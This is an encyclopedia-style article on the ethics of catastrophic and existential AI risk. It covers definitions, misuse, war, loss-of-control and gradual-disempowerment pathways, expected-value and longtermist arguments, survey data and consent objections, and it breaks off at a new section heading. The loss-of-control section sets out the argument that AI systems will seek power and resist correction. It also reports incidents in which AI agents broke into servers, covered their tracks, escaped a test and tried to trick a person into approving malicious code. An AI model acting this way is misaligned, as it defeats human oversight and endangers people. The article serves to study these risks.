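# The ethics of catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence: the main moral arguments, the duties of researchers and states, and the dispute over present harms

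## What is meant by a large-scale threat from AI

Many of the people who build artificial intelligence (AI) think it could one day kill a large part of humanity, or leave people alive but no longer in control of their own future. The ethics of catastrophic AI risk is the moral debate about this possibility. Philosophers, computer scientists, company executives and campaigners argue over what kind of wrong such a disaster would be, whether anyone may risk it, how much good people should give up to avoid it, and how it compares with the harm AI already does. The philosophical debate grew out of older work on nuclear war and human extinction. Public debate dates mostly from the spring of 2023, when well-known researchers and executives signed two open letters about the danger.

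People who debate AI risk often misunderstand each other because they have different disasters in mind. A plague that kills ten million people, a permanent dictatorship and human extinction are all large-scale threats, but they differ in who is wronged and who is to blame.

### Catastrophic, existential and extinction risk

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of a major war or pandemic, whether or not humanity recovers. Existential risk is the chance of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Extinction risk, the narrowest term, is the chance that every human dies.

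Writers differ widely on how much harm counts as "catastrophic". *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sets the threshold at several million deaths or severe disruption of the world's social and political order, and treats existential risk as a subset of catastrophic risk. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) require that a disaster affect about a tenth of the world's population, or about 800 million people today, and they use the word only for disasters that allow recovery. Their examples are the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe, and the influenza of 1918, which killed 50 to 100 million people. An attack that killed five million people in one country and affected few others would be catastrophic under the first definition but not the second.

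The standard definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012; printed in *Global Policy* in 2013), he calls a risk existential if it threatens the early extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Extinction is the first of his four classes of existential risk. In the second, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, which is roughly the greatest possible productivity and control over nature. In the third, it reaches maturity in a form that is flawed beyond repair. In the fourth, it reaches maturity in good shape but later ruins its prospects.

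Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, defines existential catastrophe more briefly than Bostrom, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This covers more than extinction. Ord sorts the possibilities into a world without humans, a world without civilisation, and a world whose civilisation survives but is locked into a terrible form. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, calls Ord's and Bostrom's definitions "essentially equivalent", because Ord leaves extinction out of the wording only because an extinct humanity has no potential left.

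Both philosophers use "humanity" loosely to include any intelligent descendants people might have or make. Oddly, this means that if machines killed everyone and went on to live rich conscious lives, the event might not count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves accepts this, provided that the successors have the intelligence and sentience that made humans special. "Extinction risk" is a better term for the concern of someone who objects to AI because it might kill them and their children.

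Extinction is also the hardest of these outcomes to argue for. People live all over the world in very different circumstances, and Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that a financial collapse, a regional war or even an unprecedented disaster does not by itself imply that everyone dies. An argument that everyone would die has to explain why intervention, adaptation and every refuge would fail. They therefore distinguish between extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, in which people may live in comfort but have no realistic way to regain influence over the direction of civilisation.

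In practice, few participants are so careful. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found that people on both sides use terms loosely. Among the critics, the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini moves between lethal weapons, individual deaths and structural violence without distinguishing them, and Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, uses "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" interchangeably. Among those who warn of the risk, Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the field, appears to treat "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms, and a well-known overview by Dan Hendrycks and co-authors uses two of these terms without saying how they differ.

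Swoboda and colleagues recognise that philosophers use "existential risk" more broadly, but propose to understand it primarily as the risk of extinction, because most of the present debate is about extinction. This definition would be tidier, but it would make permanent dictatorship a marginal case. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) draw the line differently, including near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, but excluding a world in which AI systems hold political control and leave people free in their private lives. Sienicki and Sienicki would count that arrangement as existential if it were permanent.

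Differences in definition matter when people put a number on the risk. According to the Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, while Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the same company, put the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10%. Readers cannot tell whether the two estimates agree, because "really, really badly" is not a defined outcome.

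### Four ways it could happen

The first pathway is deliberate misuse, and engineered disease is the usual example. AI models can give people without training expert knowledge about dangerous organisms, while gene synthesis is becoming cheaper and easier to get. A small group, or one person, can then attempt what once took a team of specialists, and the resulting disease spreads by itself. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 demonstration in which researchers repurposed an AI system for finding medicines and generated thousands of candidate chemical weapons, some of them potentially deadlier than any known agent. These candidates existed only on a computer, and turning them into weapons would take further work. Still, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not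 rule out meaningful help to novices who want to build biological weapons.

The second pathway is war. A government could connect AI to the systems that detect an attack or advise on the response. If the AI misread a signal, or somebody fed it a false one, commanders with minutes to decide might act on its output, and the other side might retaliate. Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end* reports that researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, think AI could not at present cause the use of nuclear weapons, because command systems have strict safeguards. They added that this could change if states bring AI into the decision-making chain or if an AI gains unauthorised access to it.

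Ord tells a story that shows how a person in that chain can either move toward a nuclear launch or refuse one. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, the captain of a Soviet submarine under depth-charge attack ordered his crew to ready a nuclear torpedo, and the political officer agreed. Vasili Arkhipov, the flotilla commander, happened to be aboard and refused.

The third pathway, loss of control, is the one that worries AI researchers most and outsiders find hardest to credit. It means a situation in which AI systems pursue goals of their own and people can no longer correct or stop them. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives a standard version of the argument, and *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) sets out its premises in a table. Shortened, and with the reasons filled in, it runs:

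1. Companies will build AI systems that can plan, act in the world and outdo people at the tasks that bring power.
2. It is hard to specify what such a system should pursue, so some systems will end up with goals that their makers did not intend.
3. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running and gains resources, so some of these systems will seek power and resist correction.
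4. Some will succeed, to the point where humanity permanently loses the power to decide its own future.
5. That loss would be an existential catastrophe.

The usual illustration of the second premise is King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for and could no longer eat. The third rests on the fact that a machine cannot finish its task, whatever the task is, if people switch it off, so it does not require the machine to be conscious or to hate anyone. The fifth premise, unlike the others, is a value judgement, and someone could accept the other four and reject it.

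Swoboda and colleagues add an "intelligence explosion" to their version of the argument. In this step, an AI improves its own abilities, becomes better at improving them, and quickly reaches superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. Carlsmith does not think the argument needs a sudden jump, and that seems right, since a slow loss of control would be enough if people failed to reverse it.

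Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each premise in the chain needs its own evidence and that support for one does not carry over to the next. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time posed no immediate risk of this kind. The Hindustan Times reports that a swarm of AI agents inside OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has since broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, taken control of servers and tried to cover its tracks. It also reports that agents from Anthropic escaped from a British government test and tried to trick a person into approving malicious code. These incidents support the second and third premises but bear much less on the fourth, which is about permanence. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, told Gulf News that the doomsday arguments are "sci-fi" and help the companies to recruit.

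Cappelen and colleagues place the burden of proof on anyone who expects humanity to survive. Such a person, they argue, must believe at least one of four things: that the science will stall, that the world will ban the dangerous research, that powerful systems will have harmless goals, or that people will reliably detect and disable the systems that don't. They find a serious difficulty with each. The exercise is useful, although a sceptic may answer that these difficulties are as speculative as the disaster itself.

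The fourth pathway has no decisive moment. Offices, courts, armies and hospitals hand decisions to AI because it is cheaper or better. People then lose the skills and bargaining power that came with making those decisions, and eventually taking them back becomes so difficult that no one is willing to do it. The report by Bengio and colleagues gives a small example from a clinical study, in which clinicians' ability to find tumours unaided was about 6% lower after several months of AI-assisted diagnosis. An accumulative catastrophe would require many such losses, together with other harms such as fraud and concentrated power, to weaken society until it failed. Sienicki and Sienicki add that delegation alone does not show a loss of control, because people who keep the right and the means to revise the arrangement are still in control.

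### Who would be to blame

These accounts differ in who is responsible. If a terrorist uses a model to make a virus, the terrorist is the murderer, and the company that supplied the model is at most reckless or negligent. If an AI system escapes control, its users may have done nothing wrong, and the blame falls on the developer who released the system without being able to check its goals. If AI helps to start a war, the state that built it into its weapons is responsible, though it will claim that a faster rival left it no choice. If society drifts into dependence on AI, nobody in particular is to blame. Grey and Segerie, who sort AI risks by causal responsibility, concede that in this last case responsibility is spread over so many actors that the ordinary ways of holding people to account stop working.

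*TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of AI risks to society, sorts them mainly by what the technology's creators intended and whether the technology serves those intentions. This is closer to how moral and legal judgement works, since people blame a poisoner more than a careless chemist. But the same event often fits more than one description. Suppose that a company cuts its safety tests short to beat a competitor, and a criminal then uses the model to attack a power grid. The company can call this misuse, while the victims can say that it knew of the danger and hurried anyway. The company can reply that competition left it no choice, and Bengio and colleagues do describe competitive pressure on firms to spend less on safeguards. Even a loss of control can have an obvious culprit, since *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that somebody might release a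 highly autonomous system on purpose.

So the choice of scenario affects how people judge the companies morally. The companies tend to look like guardians when the discussion is about terrorists, and like the source of the danger when it is about misaligned machines.

### The 2023 statement and its comparison

The best-known public claim about AI and extinction is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released on 30 May 2023. It says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...". Fortune (2023) counted more than 300 signatories at release. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists; the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic; the people who wrote the standard AI textbook; professors from Chinese universities; and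 specialists in pandemics, climate and nuclear technology. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that leaders from Meta had not signed.

The signatories committed themselves to less than the coverage suggested. The word "alongside" describes how high a priority the risk should be, not how likely extinction is. The headline of the press release went further and put the risk "on scale with nuclear war".

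However, comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war implies a moral claim. Most people accept that governments must prepare for those dangers without waiting for proof that they will happen, and must do so together because the dangers cross borders. If AI belongs in the same class, the same duties seem to apply. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, drew that conclusion the day the statement was released, asking for the level of effort that the world has put into avoiding nuclear war. But the statement does not assign the duty to anyone, so an executive could sign it and train a larger model the same day without contradicting it.

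The other open letter of that spring, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), was much more specific. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose it if the laboratories would not. It also placed the burden of proof on developers, who should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be good and the risks manageable. Its statement that "such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders" is an objection to who decides, and would stand even if the risk were small. The letter listed propaganda and lost jobs alongside loss of control, and cited work by Timnit Gebru, later a prominent critic of the focus on extinction.

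The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war fails in at least two ways. First, AI is a commercial product that people want, whereas preventing every pandemic would deprive the world of nothing. By February 2026, at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, according to Bengio and colleagues, who also report productivity gains of 15 to 30% in most workplace experiments and useful applications in healthcare, science and education. Fulfilling a duty to hold AI back therefore means losing benefits, possibly including a new medicine that might have saved someone's life. Second, AI has identifiable makers, several of whom signed the statement, while a natural pandemic has no maker.

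The other failure is that pandemics have killed tens of millions of people and two cities have suffered nuclear attack, but AI has caused no disaster of that size from which anyone could estimate the next. For extinction, though, none of the three has a past case. Bostrom argues that humanity has survived asteroids and volcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years, which is some evidence that it can survive another century of them. It has no such record with new technologies, so he considers the lack of past disasters weak grounds for confidence.

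### Expected value and the people who count

Arguments about rare but enormous harms usually rely on expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of saving 50 lives has an expected value of five lives.

Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes. The first will certainly save 10 million people from a disease. The second will lower the chance that AI kills everyone from 1% to 0.9%. With 8 billion people alive, the second programme saves 0.001 × 8 billion = 8 million lives in expectation, so the government should choose the first. But suppose we also count the people who will be born only if humanity survives. Assume there are 80 billion of them, or ten more generations at today's numbers, and that the disease programme does not affect how many people are born later. The second programme then saves 0.001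 × 88 billion = 88 million lives in expectation, so the government should choose it instead.

Philosophers disagree deeply about whether to count the 80 billion. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for people who exist or will exist anyway. If AI killed everyone, the 80 billion would never exist, so their absence would be worse for nobody. On an impersonal view, the loss of good future lives is itself bad, even though it deprives no one. Bostrom takes the impersonal side, assuming for simplicity that the value of a life does not depend on when it occurs or on whether the person already exists. Greaves observes that on person-affecting views it is much less clear how bad extinction would be.

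Both views take the danger seriously. Eight million lives is a great many, and both views would have favoured the work on AI if the disease programme had saved seven million people instead of ten million. The example also assumes that the work lowers the risk from 1% to 0.9%, but no one has measured such a fall. How much evidence a duty to act requires is a separate dispute.

Greaves suggests that an existential catastrophe is roughly any event that destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, where "large" might mean 50% or 90%. This definition covers cases that a strict definition based on lost potential excludes. Her example is a worldwide dictatorship that has a 1% chance of falling. Humanity has not strictly lost its potential, because a good future remains possible, but it would be strange to deny that something existential had happened. Under the expected-value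 definition, the dictatorship counts as an existential catastrophe, and so might an AI takeover that people still had some faint hope of reversing.

### From the pause letter to 2026

The pause letter is dated 22 March 2023. A week later, Kahn (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the count later passed 31,000. The extinction statement followed on 30 May. Governments held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England that November, and met again in Seoul in May 2024 and in Paris in February 2025. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. The call has gathered more than 134,000 signatures. The second *International AI Safety Report* appeared in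 February 2026, ahead of a summit in India. By September 2026, after the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, prominent companies and individuals were asking for ways to slow development together, and the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, warning that it and OpenAI were racing to build technologies that "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The Hindustan Times reports that David Sacks, an investor and informal adviser to President Trump, described Anthropic's warnings and calls for regulation as part of a "regulatory capture agenda" to burden smaller competitors with new rules.

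## The view that extinction is worst because it ends the future

The best-known argument that extinction is uniquely bad comes from the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Almost everybody ranks them in that order, from best to worst. Parfit asked whether the gap between peace and the 99% war is bigger than the gap between the 99% war and extinction.

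Measured by deaths alone, the 99% war makes the greater difference. It kills 7.92 billion of the 8 billion people alive, and extinction adds only 80 million. Parfit expected most people to answer this way and thought they were wrong. As Thorstad recounts in *High risk, low reward* (2023), the survivors of the 99% war would suffer terribly, but they could recover over centuries. Extinction would prevent every later life and put an end to families, science and music. On this impersonal view, the last 80 million deaths therefore matter more than all the others.

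### How large the future might be

Parfit's argument becomes stronger as the future gets longer. Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) estimates how many possible lives are lost by delaying the use of the stars' energy, which now goes to waste. If each of the roughly 10¹³ stars in our local supercluster of galaxies could support 10 billion people, then every second of delay in settling them loses more than 10 trillion possible lives. This seems to favor developing technology as fast as possible.

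Bostrom concludes that a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total wellbeing, should put safety far ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could cause would last years or decades. If the future is a billion years long, raising the chance of having it by one percentage point is worth 10 million years of delay.

Bostrom admits that the conclusion changes if only existing people count. Extinction would then deprive the 6 billion people alive in 2003 of about 40 years of life each, a disaster he puts in the same range as world poverty and disease. Those people might also want technology to develop faster, if it could arrive in time to save them from old age. He returned to this trade-off between speed and safety in a 2026 paper.

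Bostrom's "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013) makes the case without assuming that humanity settles space. If a billion people live on Earth at any time, each for a hundred years, and this continues for a billion years, there will be 10¹⁶ lives, or 10 million billion. Cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is then worth 100 million lives in expectation. Ord takes a similar view in *The Precipice* and describes humanity as still in its infancy.

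This line of thought grew into longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend a stronger version, which holds that the most important feature of what people do today is its effect on the far future. They estimate that we should expect at least 10²⁴ future beings. Most of that number comes from scenarios they consider uncertain, such as space settlement and conscious software, because even a small chance of an enormous population dominates the average. They therefore also run their argument on a "restricted" estimate of 10¹⁴, which assumes that humanity stays on Earth and dies out after about a million years, as a typical mammal species does.

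### The premise that makes the difference

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, applies the reasoning to the release of a new AI model. Suppose the model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone:

- Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, the expected cost is 0.000001 × 8 billion = 8,000 lives.
- Counting Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future people, it is 0.000001 × 10¹⁶ = 10 billion lives.

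The model, the disaster and the probability are the same in both lines. The second answer is over a million times larger only because it includes people who will never be born if the disaster happens. Whether these lives count at all matters much more than how much weight they get. Even if a future life counted for only a millionth of a present one, the future would still add 10,000 lives to the expected loss, more than the 8,000 from everyone alive today.

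The argument also assumes that the future lives would be worth living. Another premise, which Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley state in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, is that the importance of those lives does not depend on when they happen. Beckstead, in *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, asks whether additional periods of flourishing have diminishing value, since someone might think that the ten-millionth good century adds little to the ones before it. Finally, the argument makes the shaky factual assumption that the 10¹⁶ people would exist if this particular disaster did not happen.

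Greaves and MacAskill's figures can be used to check whether the premise changes what anyone should do. They assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction over the coming century, and they guess that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would remove at least 1% of that risk. Each $100 would then reduce the chance of catastrophe by one in a trillion. If 10¹⁴ people would otherwise live in the future, that reduction saves 100 lives in expectation, while $100 spent on bed nets against malaria saves about 0.025.

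If we count only the 8 billion people alive today and assume that the catastrophe would kill them all, the $100 spent on AI saves 0.008 lives, a third as many as the same sum spent on bed nets. But the assumed risk of 0.1% is deliberately low. Greaves and MacAskill report that expert judgement tends to fall between 1% and 10%, and at 1% the AI spending saves 0.08 lives, more than the bed nets do, even without counting future generations. They concede that no hard quantitative evidence supports such estimates. Still, the comparison suggests that the impersonal premise is decisive mainly for people who think the danger is small or very hard to reduce.

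### People who never exist

The obvious objection, a person-affecting one, is that nobody would exist to suffer the loss. A couple who decide not to have a child do not wrong the child they might have had, and most people would find it bizarre to grieve for her.

Defenders of the impersonal view reply that this reasoning has implausible implications. Almost any large policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so within a few generations it changes which people exist. Suppose a government buries nuclear waste carelessly and makes life miserable for everyone 300 years later. Those people would not have been born under a more careful policy, so if their lives are still worth living, the carelessness was not worse for any of them. Bostrom notes that on the person-affecting view, changing who will exist gives no general moral reason to act. Many people find this harder to accept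 than the claim that people who will never be born matter.

Both views have difficulties. If missing lives count, it is hard to explain why people have no duty to have as many happy children as possible. Ignoring those lives makes it hard to explain why burying the waste was wrong.

An intermediate position is that extinction would leave people's projects unfinished and end their cultures and traditions, so those who care about such things have a reason to prevent it beyond avoiding their own deaths. Contractualists, who ask what each person could reasonably object to, offer another argument that doesn't count unborn lives. These accounts can explain why extinction is worse than the number of deaths suggests, but they cannot justify multiplying by 10¹⁶.

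### Small chances of enormous losses

Blaise Pascal argued that people should bet on God's existence because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. Some expected-value arguments about extinction look uncomfortably similar. Häggström observes that crossing a street has some chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped to start the First World War. He puts that chance above 10⁻³⁰. On some of Bostrom's larger estimates of the future, even a 10⁻³⁰ chance of extinction means an expected loss of trillions of lives, so expected-value reasoning would imply that nobody should ever cross a street.

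Thornley's *Summary: The Case for Strong Longtermism* gives a better example than the street. It might seem fanatical to spend $1 billion on AI alignment for a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe when the same money would almost certainly help many people now. The street example is weaker because staying at home might also start a catastrophe, and nobody can tell whether going out or staying in is more likely to do so.

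Greaves and MacAskill regard this as one of the most pressing objections to their view. They reply that refusing to act on small probabilities also has implausible consequences. Given a choice between saving one life for certain and a 99% chance of saving a thousand, most people would take the chance of saving a thousand. They would probably also accept a slightly lower probability of saving a million, and then a slightly lower one of saving a billion. Enough such steps lead to a tiny chance of saving an enormous number, and anyone who rejects that final gamble has to say which step was the mistake. This is a difficulty for the critic, though it may only show that everyone's principles have implausible implications in some cases.

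A more practical reply is that the AI case isn't very Pascalian. A 1-in-100,000 chance is small but ordinary, and a driver who wears a seat belt for a single trip is guarding against something less likely. The estimates of the future's size are more suspect, because even a very small credence in galactic settlement can dominate the calculation. Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate avoids this problem. Of their three examples, only further spending on AI still does better than bed nets on that estimate, while further spending on asteroids and pandemics does worse.

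Häggström thinks longtermism has a lot going for it, but he has come to see it as an "impractical detour" in arguing for action on AI. He puts the current risk well into double-digit percentages and sees no need to argue about people a million years away when everyone now living is in danger. That seems right for someone who accepts his estimate, but someone who puts the risk at one in a million cannot so easily leave future people out of the argument.

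### If the danger never passes

Thorstad grants nearly all of his opponents' assumptions, including that future people count, that their wellbeing adds up, and that expected value is the right guide. He objects that if the risk of extinction is as high as they warn, the future they want to save probably won't be very long.

Bostrom's 10¹⁶ people will exist only if humanity lasts another ten million centuries. Thorstad (2023) calculates in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that humanity has even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long only if the risk of extinction stays below about two in a million per century. Ord puts the existential risk by 2100 at one in six. If later centuries are similarly dangerous, preventing one disaster only delays extinction until another occurs.

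*High risk, low reward* makes this precise with a model that Thorstad takes from Ord. The model assumes that every century of human life has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The chance of surviving i centuries is then (1 − r)ⁱ, and the expected value of all future centuries is v(1 − r)/r. This equals the value of only four centuries if the risk is 20% per century, but nearly a thousand if it is 0.1%.

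Suppose that people cut this century's risk by a fraction f. Their chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. If they survive, the expected value of their future is v/r, counting the present century. The benefit is the product of the two, which is f × v because r cancels out. So halving the risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk started at 20% or at 2%. A higher starting risk makes the same proportional cut more likely to save humanity, but it also shortens the future humanity can expect.

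This greatly lowers the 10 billion figure. Greaves and MacAskill use 10 billion lives per century for a future on Earth. If the extinction risk is 20% in every century, an additional one-in-a-million chance of extinction means an expected loss of about 50,000 lives. That is more than the 8,000 from counting only people now alive, but far less than 10 billion.

Anyone who thinks that the risk is high and that reducing it has astronomical value therefore needs a further claim, which Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis. It holds that the danger is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. He compares it to having a 20% chance of dying each day. If this lasts for a weekend and a long life follows, it makes sense to spend almost everything on surviving. If it lasts for a year, survival is so unlikely that one might as well enjoy the time. His figures for a 10% cut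 in this century's risk, from a starting level of 20%, show how quickly the value falls. They are in units of the value of one century:

| Risk per century after the perils end | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Thorstad doubts that the perils will end so soon or so completely. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser and more united. But uniting all nations would multiply the population that a government cares about by at most twenty, and Thorstad thinks the hypothesis needs a far larger change. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety because they have more to lose. Thorstad considers this among the best arguments, but objects that Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of the danger, whereas people who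 worry about AI and engineered disease blame technology.

Thorstad deliberately sets aside the reply most relevant here, that AI itself could end the time of perils, saying only that the issue is too difficult for one paper. A superintelligence that did what people wanted might manage pandemics, wars and later inventions far better than governments do. If so, surviving the arrival of AI could secure a very long future, and a small reduction in the risk could again have enormous value. This reply is awkward for anyone who wants AI developers to stop, because it depends on a successful superintelligence to make the future safe.

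### Replacing humanity

If what matters is the total of good lives, it may not matter who lives them. Greaves and MacAskill, like Bostrom and Ord, allow that humanity's descendants might be machines. They point out that an AI takeover need not reduce the future population, since the AI might fill the galaxy with conscious machines to do its work. The harm would then depend largely on how well those machines' lives went.

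AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) criticizes total utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the greatest sum of wellbeing, whoever enjoys it. If AI systems can feel, and get far more pleasure than people do from the same amount of energy, then giving the machines everything would produce the greatest sum, even if no humans were left. Philosophers have long used an imaginary "utility monster" of this kind as a reason to reject utilitarianism, and the essay argues that companies might now build one.

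The essay draws on a paper by Bostrom and Carl Shulman, which describes a compromise in which such machines receive 99.99% of all resources and humans keep the rest. The essay also cites an estimate by Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, that about 10% of AI professionals would be comfortable with human extinction because they think AI would be morally superior.

The charge is correct about the theory, because a total utilitarian who was certain of the facts would have to approve of the replacement. But nobody knows whether machines can feel anything, and a utilitarian who wrongly assumed that they could would have exchanged humanity for a universe with no wellbeing in it. That is a strong utilitarian reason to keep humans around, though it would weaken if there were good evidence that machines can feel.

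Someone can believe that the loss of future lives is bad without accepting total utilitarianism. They can hold that extinction is worst because it ends the future and also that it is wrong to kill 8 billion people to make room for happier beings. Greaves and MacAskill say their case does not depend on utilitarianism, and they offer a separate argument meant to hold under moral theories that recognise other duties.

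The essay makes a weaker case that actual utilitarians are a threat. Its evidence consists largely of marriages, a shared house and careers in effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good. It acknowledges that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction, but warns that they might accept some risk of it for the sake of a vast and happy future, for instance by releasing an AI they trusted after the public had voted to keep humans in charge. That is possible, but people with quite different motives also take risks with other people's lives.

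The essay prefers "Eigenism", which weights each person's wellbeing by how closely connected they are to the person deciding. This protects humans against replacement by machines, but it also seems to give very little weight to strangers a million years from now. Anyone who adopted it to escape the replacement problem would therefore also lose most of Parfit's argument.

### How ordinary people judge extinction

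Psychologists have tested Parfit's guess about what most people think. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) first asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78% said yes. The researchers then gave 1,251 people in Britain a version of the three outcomes, which were no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. They used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more believable. Participants who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which gap in badness was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% or the one between 80% and 100%. Schubert and colleagues counted those who chose the second gap as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

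Each participant saw one of five versions. The plain version had no further information. Two others reduced the immediate horror, by making the victims zebras or by making people sterile instead of killing them. Another reminded participants that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived. The last promised survivors a very long future without war, crime or depression. The researchers repeated the experiment with 855 Americans, and ran the plain and utopian versions with 196 Oxford students and 71 people who called existential risk their most important cause. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who gave the expected ranking:

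| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People committed to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about what most people think. Schubert and colleagues think participants focus on the immediate deaths and forget the long term, and the rise from 23% to 50% after a short reminder supports this. The sterility result is less solid because the difference from the plain version was not statistically significant in the American sample.

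Half of the British participants who received the reminder still disagreed with Parfit, as did most of the Americans. Large majorities agreed with him only when the question guaranteed a wonderful future, which nobody can do in real life, so the results do not show that the public agrees with him once it thinks properly. Some participants may hold a person-affecting view. When the researchers asked the first American group whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, the average answer was 4.45 on a seven-point scale, close to the midpoint.

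Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, studied how much priority people give to preventing extinction. When 251 Americans ranked eight issues, reducing the risk of extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Americans still thought extinction possible, with a median estimate of 5% for the chance of it happening within a century. The median in a Chinese sample was 15%. But the median American said the chance would have to reach 30% for prevention to become society's top priority, and the median Chinese participant said 40%.

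The researchers then tried to change people's minds. They taught some of 568 American participants to multiply probabilities by consequences and told them to use the method in their answers. Most passed the practice questions, yet they gave extinction no higher priority than the untrained participants did. Coleman and colleagues suggest that such priorities may be relatively fixed. They acknowledge that they did not closely examine another possible explanation, that people care more about relieving suffering now than about safeguarding humanity's future.

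## The view that no one may gamble with the lives of people now alive

The moral case against risky AI development can rest entirely on the 8 billion people alive today. A few companies expose all of them to some risk of death without asking their permission. If that is wrong, it is wrong in the way drunk driving is wrong, whatever one thinks about people who might never be born.

Häggström opens his 2025 paper with a thought experiment. You are in the back seat of a taxi with your two closest relatives when a canal bridge ahead begins to lift. The annoyed driver asks whether to try jumping the gap. You would say no, because the jump would save only five minutes and carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car.

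Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5. He concedes that the cases differ. Nobody knows the probability that a new model will cause a catastrophe, the stakes are far larger on both sides, and the driver at least asked. He thinks each difference makes Altman's duty of restraint stronger than the driver's.

The lack of consent clearly does, but the other two differences are less one-sided. An unknown probability might be far below 1%. The taxi case is also easy because five minutes is worth so little. If one passenger were having a heart attack and the hospital was across the canal, a 1% risk might be worth taking, and some people similarly defend AI development by arguing that refusing the risk would also lead to deaths. OpenAI released GPT-5 that month without catastrophe, but this does little to justify the decision,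 since a driver who lands safely has still gambled with the passengers' lives.

Häggström finds one precedent for risking everyone's lives, the first nuclear test in July 1945. Physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them studied the problem and thought this very unlikely, but in their report, dated the year after the test, they still called further work "highly desirable". He sees a parallel in OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, where the company judged that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources, but said that the risks needed more research. Unlike AI developers, the physicists could at least use calculations to work towards an answer, and we now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited.

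### How much risk is too much

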